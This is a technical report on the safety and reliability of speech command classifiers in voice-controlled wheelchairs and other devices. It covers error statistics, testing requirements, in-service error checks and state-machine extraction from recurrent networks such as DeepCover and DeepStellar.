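*EasyCall corpus* (2021) provides suitable Italian recordings of impaired speech. Its 31 dysarthric and 24 healthy speakers recorded 37 commands and 30 other phrases, some chosen because they are easy to confuse with a command, as with "tra" (between) and "tre" (three).

People often say command words such as "no", "go" and "right" in conversation without addressing a device, whereas few say "Alexa" unless they want the device. If a wheelchair user tells a friend "you're right" and the classifier outputs "right", the chair turns even though the label matches the word and there is no logic error. Dubois and colleagues excluded the equivalent cases from their count by discarding every activation near a spoken wake word, so their rates would be too low for a device that responds to everyday words without a wake word first.

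### Timing and pressure

A test clip always contains the whole word, but people using a device can speak too early, too late or in pieces. *Investigating the Accessibility of Voice Assistants With Impaired Users* analysed videos of people with impairments using a voice assistant. Accuracy averaged 58.5%. Of the 182 errors, 75 were in phrasing, 74 in timing and only 14 in pronunciation. Many participants began their command before the assistant had finished responding to its wake word. One person made 30 of the 74 timing errors, so the split depends heavily on a few individuals.

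Vigouroux, Vella and colleagues (2023), in *Design recommendations based on speech analysis for disability-friendly interfaces*, found a similar mixture when seven people with different disabilities tried to control home equipment by voice. The causes of failure included noise, unclear speech, awkward pauses and a microphone channel that opened at the wrong moment. Single-word commands remove most of the phrasing errors but not the timing errors, and a classifier that receives only the end of "stop" may well label it "up".

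A wheelchair's movement can change how its user speaks. *Development of a Sensing Platform Based on Hands-Free Interfaces* describes a trial with two volunteers, who sometimes found it hard to give clear instructions while the wheelchair was moving because they felt under pressure. The voice module also failed to recognise commands in time. Warden's volunteers were under no such pressure, so his collection can't contain many examples of a frightened "stop", the command a user heading for a staircase would most need the classifier to recognise.

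When a command is missed, the cause may lie outside the network. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a classification of dictation errors, notes that an online service's speech detection software can lose a word before the model receives it. Someone outside the company can't tell from the transcript whether the word was lost there or in the model.

### The software and hardware that run the model

The same weights can produce different outputs for the same recording when the chip or software changes. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, which differs between chips and software libraries.

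In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) measured how much settings affect the output of text classifiers. They trained 180 classifiers, excluded the 22 that barely beat guessing, and ran the rest on the same texts under different settings. Repeated runs with the same settings gave bit-for-bit identical scores, so every difference they found came from a change in settings.

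The biggest effect came from padding, not rounding. Software often processes several texts together and pads the shorter ones with blank tokens until all have the same length. In the classifiers based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the blanks go on the left and move every real word to a later position. These models add a different set of learned numbers at each position, so the network receives a different input even though the text hasn't changed. Changing the amount of padding changed about a fifth of their labels, but none of the labels from classifiers based on BERT, a Google model, where the blanks go on the right.

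Rounding had smaller effects. Processing more texts together changed no labels in 226,104 comparisons with 32-bit numbers, but in a 16-bit format it moved the probability of one prediction by 56.7 percentage points.

The researchers also moved whole classifiers from a graphics processor to an ordinary processor that calculates with 8-bit integers. Developers often do something similar with command classifiers, training them on a large machine and then compressing them for a cheap chip. After the move, standard BERT classifiers changed about 0.3% of their labels. A GPT-2 design that compares how likely the text would be under each label changed 5.6% on average, and 39% in the worst case. BERT is the closer comparison because its final layer produces one score per label, as a speech command network's does.

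Kasa and colleagues prove a condition under which no such change can alter the label. Let m be the gap between the two highest probabilities in the original run. Let TV, the total variation, be half the sum of the changes in all the probabilities, ignoring their signs. The label is safe if

m > 2 × TV

For example, TensorFlow's clip of "no" scored 82% for "no" and 14% for "go", so the gap m is 0.68. For "go" to tie with "no", the fall in "no" and the rise in "go" must add up to at least 0.68, which makes TV at least 0.34. A clip that scored 45% and 43% could change its label at a TV of 0.01. Rounding therefore changes labels mainly where the network was almost undecided. Padding can move the probabilities much further, so a wide gap gives less protection against it.

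The condition also provides a way to check for label changes. The researchers recalculated only the predictions with a small gap, using the original settings, and caught all 44 changes in a held-out set while repeating 22% of the work. To do this, a wheelchair would need space to store a second, uncompressed copy of the model.

All these measurements are on text, and Kasa and colleagues leave other kinds of input to future work, so the percentages can't be applied to audio. The padding fault is unlikely to take the same form in a command classifier, which usually takes a fixed one-second window, and simple convolutional and recurrent networks don't learn separate values for each position. The nearest equivalent is an error that depends on where the word falls in the window. A device analyses overlapping windows of sound, so the same "stop" comes late in one window and early in the next, and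 its scores can differ between them. This may be why the smart speakers responded to a soundtrack on one play and ignored it on the next, but an experimenter outside the device can't separate this effect from room noise or a software update.

### Trials with users

The most relevant recent trial put 20 patients aged 50 to 80 in a voice-controlled wheelchair. Hossain and Hoque (2026), in *Advancing Assistive Robotics*, ran it under medical supervision with patients from a private hospital in Bangladesh. Each of five commands had 100 trials:

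| Command | Successes in 100 trials |
|---|---|
| Forward | 100 |
| Stop | 100 |
| Left | 95 |
| Backward | 95 |
| Right | 90 |

The average is 96%, although the paper's summary gives 97%. The chair took its commands from an Android phone's speech recogniser, which is a general transcription system, so the trial doesn't give an error rate for a small command classifier. The counts also don't separate kinds of failure, so in the ten failed trials of "right", the chair may have turned left or stayed still.

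Other trials measured whether people could complete a task. The chair in *Design and validation of an intelligent wheelchair towards a clinically-functional outcome* interprets full sentences and asks for clarification when it is unsure. Its developers assessed it with an adapted version of the Wheelchair Skills Test, a standard set of manoeuvres. In such a test, a misheard command slows the user down if the chair asks about it, but may not count as a failure. In *Augmented reality during parotid surgery*, researchers tried voice control of a headset that let surgeons view three-dimensional models without putting down their instruments. They judged it feasible amid the usual disruptions of an operating theatre, although a wrong command there affects only the displayed image.

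The perfect score for "stop" in Hossain and Hoque's trial is encouraging, but 100 attempts are too few to establish a very low error rate. If "stop" failed 3% of the time, about one in 20 sets of 100 attempts would contain no failures, since 0.97^100 is roughly 0.05. The true uncertainty is larger, because the same 20 people gave all the commands and one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence would take about 3,000 independent attempts without a failure.

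## The argument for checking in service, premise by premise

Golshanrad and Faghih argue that developers must test the classifier's logic and uncover its errors in service, because a wrong label can have serious consequences in a wheelchair or a home automation system.

The conclusion needs more support than that. A wheelchair maker could agree that wrong labels are serious and respond by testing for longer before release, or by fitting obstacle sensors. A complete version of the argument has five premises:

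1. Some commands control things that can injure people.
2. Accuracy on a test set puts no limit on the rate of dangerous errors in service.
3. A wrong label usually gives the device no sign that it is wrong.
4. Some errors come from decision logic that developers can examine.
5. Checking in service prevents more harm than it causes.

Golshanrad and Faghih state the first premise and take the fourth for granted. This report adds the second, third and fifth, because without them the argument gives no reason to prefer a check in service to any other safeguard.

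### Commands that can injure someone

Ng and colleagues call a misunderstanding by Siri or Alexa trivial, but say that errors in clinical speech models can delay treatment for diseases such as Alzheimer's. How much a wrong label matters depends on what happens next, even among the commands of one device. Suppose a wheelchair uses DeepCover's eight words. It starts driving on "go" and stops on "stop", turns on "left" and "right", changes speed on "up" and "down", and sometimes asks a question that the user answers with "yes" or "no".

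| User says | Classifier outputs | What the chair does | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | go | keeps moving | collision, or a fall from a kerb or stairs |
| stop | up | speeds up | the same, at higher speed |
| left | right | turns the wrong way | collision if something is on that side |
| no | go | starts moving | injury if the user is getting in or out |
| left | no | carries on as before | user repeats the command |
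| go | stop | stays still | user repeats the command |
| yes | no | drops its question | user repeats the answer |

The consequences also depend on where the chair is. "Left" heard as "no" is a nuisance in an empty hall, but as bad as a failed "stop" if the user was turning away from a staircase. "Go" heard as "stop" is dangerous in the middle of a road.

The choice of commands can make some of these errors less harmful. In *Development of a Sensing Platform Based on Hands-Free Interfaces*, "go" moves the chair for only two seconds, while "run" keeps it moving until another command arrives. Read literally, that rule means even a mislabelled "stop" ends the movement, though the chair keeps moving if the classifier misses the "stop" altogether.

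Other devices depend on speech in similar ways. The wheelchair in *Agent-Based Intelligent Interface for Wheelchair Movement Control* lets the user send an emergency signal by voice, so a missed command can be dangerous even when the chair is still. *Scenario-Based Programming of Voice-Controlled Medical Robotic Systems* (Rogowski, 2022) describes a robot that holds an endoscope, a camera inside the patient's body. After the command "move endoscope left", the robot keeps moving until the surgeon says "stop".

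There is little evidence of actual harm. There seems to be no published report of a voice-controlled wheelchair injuring someone because it misclassified a command. That is only weak evidence of safety, because few people use these wheelchairs. According to *Voice-controlled autonomous navigation for smart wheelchairs using ROS-based SLAM*, several projects have produced only prototypes that nobody has tested thoroughly with users.

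*Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* (Ismail, 2026) describes the closest documented case. The driver of a Lynk & Co Z20 in China was on a highway at night and asked the car to turn off its reading lights. It turned off its headlights instead, and soon hit a barrier. The voice system failed to respond when the driver tried several times to wake it, and no injuries were reported (Internet Info Agency, 2026). A sales executive at Lynk & Co confirmed the incident and apologised.

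Unlike a speech command classifier, the Z20's assistant interprets whole sentences, and the press reports don't establish whether it got the words wrong or misinterpreted the request. But the crash shows that a wrong response to a spoken command can put people in danger. For wheelchairs, the first premise rests on reasoning about what the chair would do, which is hard to dispute.

### How many tests would rule out a dangerous error

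DeepCover's speech networks scored above 95% on their test set. At exactly 95%, a user who gives 200 commands a day would get about ten errors a day, or 3,650 a year. Anywhere from none to most of those errors could be a "stop" classified as "go".

The maker could count dangerous errors separately and set a limit, say one a year. At 73,000 commands a year, that is one dangerous error in 73,000 commands. A short calculation gives the number of error-free test commands needed to support the claim that the classifier meets this limit.

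Let p be the chance of a dangerous error on each command. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, give the chance of at least one failure in n independent inputs as 1 − (1 − p)^n. The chance of no failures is therefore (1 − p)^n. The maker wants a trial so long that a classifier at the limit would have only a 5% chance of getting through it without a dangerous error:

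(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is −2.996 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. When p is 1/73,000, n is about 219,000. If one dangerous error occurs during the trial, the maker needs about 346,000 commands to support the same claim.

By the same rule, n tests without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n. TensorFlow's tutorial used 832 test clips. Even if none had produced a dangerous confusion, the true rate could still have been 0.36%, or 263 dangerous errors a year.

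A 95% confidence level here does not mean a 95% chance of a year without a dangerous error. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that kind of chance directly. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, the chance that software survives a further time t, after a time t₀ without failure, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

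So after 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. By the same formula, applied to commands instead of hours, a classifier that has passed the 219,000-command trial has a 75% chance of running for a year without a dangerous error. For a 95% chance, it would have to pass a trial of 1,387,000 commands.

The wheelchair trial is large but not impossible, since it amounts to three years of commands from one user, or 11 days from a hundred users. Butler and Finelli wrote about aircraft, where the requirement can be a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. At that rate, one copy of the system would run for over a million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies would run for 114 years before one of them failed. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics,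 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability that way.

Making the trial representative is harder. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test results predict failures in service only if the test inputs statistically resemble real ones, and that the same program can be much less reliable for one user than for another. Suppose one user in a hundred has a speech impairment and experiences one dangerous error in every 730 commands, while the other users experience none. The average across all users is one in 73,000, so the classifier meets the limit, but the user with the impairment experiences 100 dangerous errors a year.

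Developers can't avoid the problem by making altered copies of their recordings. DeepCover's dataset has about 1,000 clips of each word. Altering each clip of "stop" 219 times would produce about 219,000 tests, but they would contain only about 1,000 distinct utterances, and a fault that affects one copy of an utterance would often affect the others.

The second premise therefore holds for ordinary test sets. A large trial with real users could establish an upper bound on the average rate of dangerous errors, but not on each user's rate.

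### Errors that give no warning

Many faults in ordinary software make a program crash or report an error, which other code can detect. But a classifier's mistake is still a valid output. If the classifier labels a spoken "stop" as "go", the motor controller receives the same command it would if the user had said "go".

The user will notice the error, but only after the chair has moved. In *Voice-controlled autonomous navigation*, the delay from voice to motion was 0.8 seconds. If a chair travels at one metre a second and the user takes a second to notice the error and say "stop", the chair covers 1.8 metres before it responds. The correction also has to go through the classifier that just failed, often in the same noise. The driver of the Z20 had a similar problem when they could not wake the voice system to turn the lights back on.

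### Logic that developers can examine

The evidence for the fourth premise is mixed. The white-noise rule found errors that recording quality couldn't easily explain, so some errors come from decision logic. But methods that try to show what the logic responds to gave inconsistent results at the level of detail needed for single words.

A check in service doesn't need an explanation, only some pattern inside the network that is more common when the label is wrong. In a recurrent network, the sequence of hidden states is a natural place to look, and Golshanrad and Faghih trained their error predictor on features of that sequence. Their method needs a recurrent network and, they acknowledge, a representative test set with labelled errors, which is hard to collect. A maker who lacks either one can't rely on this premise yet.

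### Weighing the benefit against the false alarms

Golshanrad and Faghih don't compare the benefits of a check with its costs. A rough comparison needs five quantities. Let d be the rate of dangerous errors per command, s the share of them that the check catches in time, and H the harm that each one does. Let f be the share of other commands that the check interrupts by mistake, and c the harm of one interruption. If dangerous errors are rare and computing costs are small, the check is worthwhile when

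d × s × H > f × c

Suppose the classifier makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 commands, and the check catches 80% of such errors but interrupts 5% of the other commands. At 200 commands a day, it prevents one dangerous error about every six days and causes ten needless interruptions a day. The check is worthwhile if a dangerous error is more than about 63 times as bad as an interruption, which seems likely for a wheelchair.

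Now suppose the classifier makes only one dangerous error a year. The same check still causes ten interruptions a day, so it is justified only if a dangerous error is more than 4,500 times as bad as an interruption. A broken hip may well be that bad, but many users would switch the check off long before it prevented one. As a classifier improves, a check on it must raise fewer false alarms to be worth using.

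The harm of an interruption depends on what the chair does when the check flags a command as doubtful. DeepCover's predictor estimates the probability of an error, and the paper leaves the response to the device maker. Ignoring a doubtful command isn't always safe. If the chair is moving and the classifier labels "stop" as "go", ignoring the "go" leaves the chair moving. Halting would be better, unless the chair is on a road crossing. The chair should usually obey a doubtful "stop" at once, because a needless halt is normally the lesser harm.

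The comparison should also include the user's alternatives. Littlewood and Strigini note that in some proposed uses, such as robotic surgery, the machine would replace a human activity that is quite prone to failure, so even a moderately dependable machine can reduce the risk. Someone who can't use a joystick may prefer a wheelchair that sometimes makes mistakes to one that keeps stopping, or to no wheelchair.

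### Would prompts or physical limits be enough?

A maker could simply program the chair to confirm each command. When the classifier outputs "go", the chair plays "Go?" and moves only if the user answers "yes". The chair then makes a wrong movement that the user has rejected only if the classifier mislabels both the command and the answer. If it mislabels 5% of words and the two errors are independent, this happens for at most 0.25% of commands, or one every two days, compared with ten wrong movements a day without confirmation. The maker doesn't need access to the network's internal states.

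The errors are unlikely to be independent, because noise or an unusual accent affects both words. Prompts also make the chair more tiring to use. With two words to recognise, only about 90% of commands succeed at the first attempt, so roughly 20 a day need repeating.

Confirmation prompts are least useful for "stop". A chair that asks "Stop?" keeps moving while it waits for an answer. If it mistakes "stop" for "go", it asks "Go?" and still keeps moving. The maker could make the chair halt at every prompt, but then every "left" would interrupt the journey. Asking only about doubtful commands would be less disruptive, but the chair would need a way to identify them, which a check in service is meant to provide.

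Physical limits are a stronger alternative because they work whatever label the classifier outputs. The chair in *Voice-controlled autonomous navigation* automatically slows down and makes an emergency stop at distances its developers calibrated by experiment. If its sensors detect a wall, misclassifying "stop" as "go" doesn't drive the chair into it.

But sensors have gaps. In *Design and validation of an intelligent wheelchair towards a clinically-functional outcome*, the chair touched objects that its lasers had missed. This usually happened in tight spaces such as doorways, where objects fell into a blind spot between sensors, but it also happened while the chair was descending a slope. The chair had no vertical laser sensing, so it could also have hit a table or a parking gate, though this didn't happen in the trials. The developers suggested adding sonar or having the user tell the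 chair to stop. With the second option, the spoken "stop" is the backup for the sensors, so it matters most when they have already failed.

A maker can also remove a dangerous function from voice control. Lynk & Co did this after the crash with an update that, according to Global Times, lets drivers turn off the headlights only by hand while the car is moving. Such a rule has to cover every voice command that could trigger the function. Ismail reports that when owners of other electric cars tried similar commands, most direct requests to turn off the headlights failed, but on some models a vague request about all the lights worked.

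For a driver who can reach a switch, the manual rule is simple and probably better than any analysis of the speech model, but it doesn't help a wheelchair user who chose voice control because they can't operate a switch. Physical limits should still come first, since they reduce the number of errors that can injure anyone. The argument for checking in service applies to the dangerous errors that remain.

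### Would longer testing be enough?

The requirement for a wheelchair is modest by aviation standards, and a small network can process 219,000 one-second clips quickly. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge that cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests feasible since their original paper. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, though other writers often attribute one to them. A company could reasonably decide to run one large trial and then release the product.

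Cheap computing makes large trials practical, but other parts of the test remain open to doubt. Littlewood and Strigini name the test harness, which runs the tests, and the oracle, which decides whether each answer is right. For speech, the oracle is usually a stored label. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a trial of 219,000 clips contains 219 wrong labels, so someone must listen to each clip where the classifier appears to have heard "stop" as "go" before counting it as an error.

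The trial's result also applies only to the version the company tested. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failure seems able to give confidence in the repair. Retraining a network can change all its weights at once, so the count of 219,000 should restart from zero after each update.

Repeated testing and repair also brings smaller gains as it goes on. In data from one command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. A network's rare errors will be just as slow to appear, although retraining doesn't remove faults one at a time, as repairing a program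 does.

A good record with earlier products adds little assurance about the next one. If a company's method has produced n products, all of them safe, and nothing else is known about the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the expected chance that the next product is safe at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90% after eight safe products.

Longer testing is still the best way to find common errors, because the people who trigger them are volunteers in a controlled trial. It is least effective for users unlike those volunteers and for changes after release, so a check in service can add the most in those cases.

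### Would a score threshold be enough?

The surrounding code can already reject a label whose score is low. This needs no second model and works with networks of any design. If a simple threshold removes most dangerous errors, there is little reason to analyse hidden states.

A threshold can't remove an error that the network makes with a high score. Such errors can occur because training rewards high scores for the right word but doesn't guarantee low scores on unfamiliar sounds. DeepCover doesn't measure how common they are. Golshanrad and Faghih compared error predictors built on two kinds of state machine, their own and one from an earlier method called DeepStellar, but did not compare either with the network's own scores. Until someone makes that comparison for the same network and commands, this objection to DeepCover's method remains unanswered. It isn't an objection to checking in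 service generally, because a score threshold is itself a simple check in service.

### Does examining the logic add anything to counting errors?

A strange internal state in a classifier hurts people only if it leads to a wrong label, so counting wrong labels measures the danger directly. Studying the classifier's logic may reveal faults that never matter. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Repairing all of those faults would have made almost no difference to users.

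But counting errors requires knowing which word was spoken, and that isn't known when the chair is in use. Counting also gives only a rate after the fact, which doesn't show whether the chair should act on the command it has just received. That check has to use something measurable at the time, such as the network's scores, its hidden states or its response to an altered copy of the recording.

Examining a network's logic can also show that errors counted separately share a cause. For example, developers who discover that a network relies on a background hum can predict where it will fail before any user encounters the failures. They still have to count errors to find out whether the prediction was right and how much the failures matter.

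### What if the check fails too?

The classifier and its check may fail on the same recordings. An error predictor like DeepCover's reads the hidden states of the network it monitors. If a slurred "stop" produces the same states as an ordinary "go", the classifier outputs "go" and the predictor detects nothing unusual.

Engineers met this problem when they tried to make software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program and combining the outputs by vote. Butler and Finelli show how much the system's reliability depends on whether the versions fail independently. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second. If the failures are independent, the chance that two versions fail together within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance of system failure in that hour could be anything from zero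 to about one in 100.

Experiments found that such programs improved on single versions, but by much less than they would have if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini attribute part of the gap to the difficulty of the inputs. An input that makes one version fail is probably a hard one, so another version is more likely to fail on it too, even if the two teams never communicated. A check that shares the classifier's training data and hidden states would probably share more of its failures than a separately written program would.

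A maker therefore can't just multiply the classifier's rate of dangerous errors by the check's overall miss rate. If the classifier makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 commands and the check misses 10% of all errors, the rate of undetected dangerous errors is one in 10,000 commands only if the check also misses 10% of the dangerous ones. The maker has to measure the miss rate on dangerous errors directly. By the rule of three, a check that catches all of 30 recorded dangerous errors may still miss up to about 10% of dangerous errors in general.

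An imperfect check can still be worth having. When it misses an error, the chair does what it would have done without the check. The harm comes from false alarms and from people who trust the check too much, such as a manufacturer who removes an obstacle sensor because the software now detects errors.

### The version that survives

These objections leave a narrower argument than the one in DeepCover. Suppose a device acts on spoken commands immediately, some wrong labels can lead to injuries despite the device's physical limits, and its users or surroundings may differ from those in its tests. Its maker then has good reason to check commands in service, provided that the response to a doubtful command is safer than obeying it and users can tolerate the number of false alarms. A check that examines decision logic must also catch dangerous errors that a score threshold with the same false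 alarm rate would miss.

The argument applies most clearly to a wheelchair for someone who can't reliably use a joystick or a switch. It also applies to Rogowski's endoscope robot, but less strongly if the surgeon can stop it another way. Rogowski notes that surgeons already control robotic endoscope holders with a foot pedal. In cars, drivers can usually reach a manual control, so restricting what voice commands can do is likely to be cheaper and more reliable than checking the classifier in service.

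Most home automation falls outside the argument, although Golshanrad and Faghih name it alongside wheelchairs. A lamp that turns on by mistake seldom hurts anyone. The argument applies better to voice control of a heater or a door lock, and to spoken calls for help. But the main danger with a call for help is that the classifier misses a word, and a check that runs only after the classifier has reported a command would never examine the missed word.

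## Extracting a state machine from the network

A check that uses a recurrent network's hidden states has to handle thousands of numbers. In DeepCover's networks, one second of speech produces 124 hidden states of 64 numbers each, or 7,936 numbers, and another recording of the same word produces different values. Golshanrad and Faghih reduce these hidden states to a state machine, a small set of states and the transitions between them. A lift door, for example, can be open, closing, closed or opening, and an engineer can check every permitted transition on one sheet of paper. Extracting a state machine from a network might make its decision logic easier to follow in the same way.

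### The construction in miniature

After training, a program runs the training recordings through the network and saves the hidden state at every time step. It groups hidden states that lie close together and treats each group as one state of the machine, so each recording becomes a trace, the sequence of states it passes through. Then the program counts how often each state follows each other state.

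Suppose a network's hidden state has only two numbers, so that each hidden state is a point on a flat map. Three recordings of four time steps take the network through these points:

| Recording | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first "stop" | (−0.8, −0.6) | (−0.5, −0.3) | (0.4, −0.5) | (0.7, −0.7) |
| second "stop" | (−0.7, −0.7) | (0.3, −0.4) | (0.6, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.8) |
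| "go" | (−0.6, −0.5) | (−0.4, 0.3) | (−0.2, 0.6) | (0.1, 0.8) |

The simplest grouping divides the map into four squares with a vertical and a horizontal line through zero. The squares are A (lower left), B (lower right), C (upper left) and D (upper right). The first "stop" has the trace A A B B, the second has A B B B, and "go" has A C C D.

Of the four transitions from A, one returns to A, two go to B and one goes to C, so their probabilities are 25%, 50% and 25%. All three transitions from B return to B. Of the two from C, one returns to C and one goes to D. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. It summarises the 24 numbers in the table as four states and six transitions.

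The chain also allows paths that no recording took. For example, it gives the path A A C D a probability of 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/2, or about 3%, once a recording is in A. We can't tell from the counts whether this is a reasonable guess about how the network would respond to another "go" or a path the network never takes.

### Laying a grid over the hidden states

A grid over two numbers is easy to draw, but each of DeepCover's hidden states contains 64 numbers. Cutting each number's range in half would make 2^64 cells, about 18 billion billion. Researchers ran into this problem in the 1990s. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) report in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* that the original demonstration of the grid method used networks with only eight hidden values.

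*Deep Cruiser* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2018) avoids the explosion in the number of states by first reducing the number of dimensions with principal component analysis. This technique finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. *Deep Cruiser* keeps three directions and cuts each into equal intervals, which divides the space into cells. A cell counts as a state only if at least one point from the training recordings falls in it.

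They applied this to DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source transcription system, whose hidden state has 2,048 numbers. Even a random fifth of its training data produced about 90 billion numbers. The size of the resulting machine depended almost entirely on how finely they cut the grid:

| Intervals per direction | Cells in the grid | States visited |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 553 |
| 20 | 8,000 | 3,291 |
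| 50 | 125,000 | 40,589 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 263,106 |

To test how the grid's fineness affects the traces, the researchers made 100 copies of each of 100 recordings, altered so slightly that a listener should hear the same words. They scored the similarity of each copy's trace to the original's by dividing the number of states both traces visit by the number that at least one visits. (In the toy example, the two "stop" recordings score 1, while the first "stop" and "go" share one state out of four and score 0.25.) Over 90% of the copies scored at least 0.3 with the coarsest grid, but over 85% scored 0.1 or less with the finest.

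Du and colleagues count this as a success because the fine grid distinguishes nearly identical recordings. It's more of a drawback for someone who wants to understand the decision logic, because if two copies of a word that sound the same pass through almost entirely different states, the machine doesn't show what they have in common.

In *DeepStellar* (2019), the same group (Du, Xie and colleagues) then tried 13 grids on each of four networks. They compared trace similarity with how much the transcripts differed, again for 10,000 altered recordings. A useful grid should give a strong negative correlation, since recordings with similar traces should get similar transcripts. For one version of DeepSpeech, the correlation was −0.25 on the coarsest grid, with 26 states, −0.54 on a grid with 65,550 states, and −0.06 on the finest, with 15.8 million states.

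The finest grids fail because they put nearly every hidden state in its own cell, so the resulting machine is more like a list of the training traces than a summary of them. For an LSTM that classifies handwritten digits, the finest grid produced 194,765 states and 213,978 transitions, or about 1.1 outgoing transitions per state.

At a suitable level of detail, traces carry information about some wrong outputs. Du and colleagues used them to detect adversarial recordings, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the network output chosen words. Their detector has a speech synthesiser read the network's transcript clearly, then compares the trace of the synthesised speech with that of the original recording. If the recording contained those words, the traces should be similar. The detector caught 89% of the adversarial recordings. Ordinary errors, such as those caused by a person slurring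 "stop", may leave less distinctive traces than these deliberate attacks.

The two papers also count transitions differently. *Deep Cruiser* gives each state a separate set of transition probabilities for each kind of input. With enough data, its state machine could show that a hiss usually moves the network from state A to B, while a vowel moves it to C. DeepStellar combines all inputs into one set of probabilities, which makes the state machine smaller but loses the record of which sounds go with which transitions.

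### Grouping by clusters

A fixed grid can also separate points that belong together. In the toy example, the last two points of "go" are close neighbours, but the vertical line at zero puts one in C and the other in D.

Golshanrad and Faghih use K-means clustering instead. A developer chooses the number of clusters, and the program places that many centres among the points. It assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. With three clusters, A and B in the toy example stay the same, and the three upper points form one cluster, C. D disappears, and the trace of "go" becomes A C C C.

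Weiss and colleagues cite a 1993 paper that already used clustering for this purpose, so the idea is older than DeepCover. Clustering suits hidden states that form clumps of different sizes, because it puts more centres where there are more points. The developer still has to choose the number of clusters, and too few will merge different behaviours into one state.

After deployment, a recording may produce a hidden state unlike any seen in training. K-means would assign it to the nearest cluster however far away it was, so Golshanrad and Faghih limit how far clusters at the edge of the training data extend. For each of these clusters, they measure the distance from its centre to its border with each neighbouring cluster and use the largest distance as the radius r. A point farther than r from the centre becomes a new state.

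In the toy example, B's centre is at (0.56, −0.60). Its border with A is 0.61 away and its border with C is 0.69 away, so r is 0.69. If a new recording reaches (0.9, 0.3), the nearest centre is B's, but it is 0.96 away, which is more than r, so the program creates a new state instead of treating the point as a visit to B.

### Four scores for a machine

To choose the number of clusters and to compare their method with DeepStellar's, Golshanrad and Faghih devised four measures. All four use only the state in which each training recording ends. Suppose a network labels 20 clips as "stop" or "go", and the clips end in three states:

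| Final state | Clips labelled "stop" | Clips labelled "go" |
|---|---|---|
| P | 11 | 1 |
| Q | 0 | 7 |
| R | 1 | 0 |

Purity is the share of clips whose label is the most common one among clips that end in the same state. Here it is (11 + 7 + 1) / 20, or 0.95. The labels are the network's own outputs, so a spoken "stop" that the network labels "go" counts as a "go".

Richness is the average number of clips per final state, here 20 / 3, or about 6.7. It is higher when the machine groups the clips into fewer final states. It is needed alongside Purity because a machine that gave every clip its own final state would have a perfect Purity of 1.

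Goodness combines the two:

Goodness = Purity^10 × Richness

The example scores 0.95^10 × 6.7, or about 4.0. Because Purity is raised to the tenth power, the score falls sharply as Purity drops. A Purity of 0.5 multiplies Richness by about 0.001, so a machine that mixes up the labels this much scores low at any realistic Richness.

Scale is the number of final states divided by the number of labels, which here is 3 / 2, or 1.5. A value of 1 is ideal. Below 1, at least two labels have to share a state, and far above 1, the machine is more complicated than the task requires.

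### DeepCover's machines

Golshanrad and Faghih trained an LSTM and a GRU, each with one recurrent layer, on the eight command words. Both networks started from random weights and made about 20 passes through the training data, which took less than an hour per network on one graphics processor. The researchers then extracted three state machines from each network. The first used DeepStellar's grid after principal component analysis. The second used a grid after linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds the directions that best separate the labels rather than those with the most spread. The third used the researchers' own clusters.

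| Network | Method | States | Purity (%) | Richness | Goodness | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | DeepStellar grid | 187,660 | 99 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 561 |
| LSTM | grid with LDA | 521 | 89 | 52 | 16.5 | 16 |
| LSTM | DeepCover | 25 | 93 | 256 | 129 | 3.1 |
| GRU | DeepStellar grid | 14 | 36 | 1,280 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| GRU | grid with LDA | 1,324 | 99 | 31 | 26.8 | 26 |
| GRU | DeepCover | 15 | 98 | 427 | 337 | 2 |

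DeepCover's machines are much smaller than all but one of the grid machines, and their Purity is still high. The exception, the 14-state grid machine for the GRU, mixes most of the labels. DeepCover also had the highest Goodness for every network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images.

### How many recordings went in

These scores also help settle whether the speech dataset had 65,000 recordings, as Golshanrad and Faghih state, or the 8,000 that TensorFlow distributes. Richness is the number of training clips divided by the number of final states, so multiplying it by the number of final states gives the number of training clips.

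For the LSTM, a Scale of 3.1 with eight labels means 25 final states, and multiplying by its Richness of 256 gives 6,400. For the GRU, a Scale of 2 would mean 16 final states, but the machine has only 15 states, so the true Scale must be 15/8, or 1.875, which the table rounds up. Multiplying 15 by the GRU's Richness of 427 gives 6,405, which matches 6,400 allowing for rounding in Richness. The four grid rows also agree with 6,400. As a test of the method, the same calculation for DeepCover's LSTM on MNIST gives 2,500 × 24, or 60,000, the size of MNIST's official training set.

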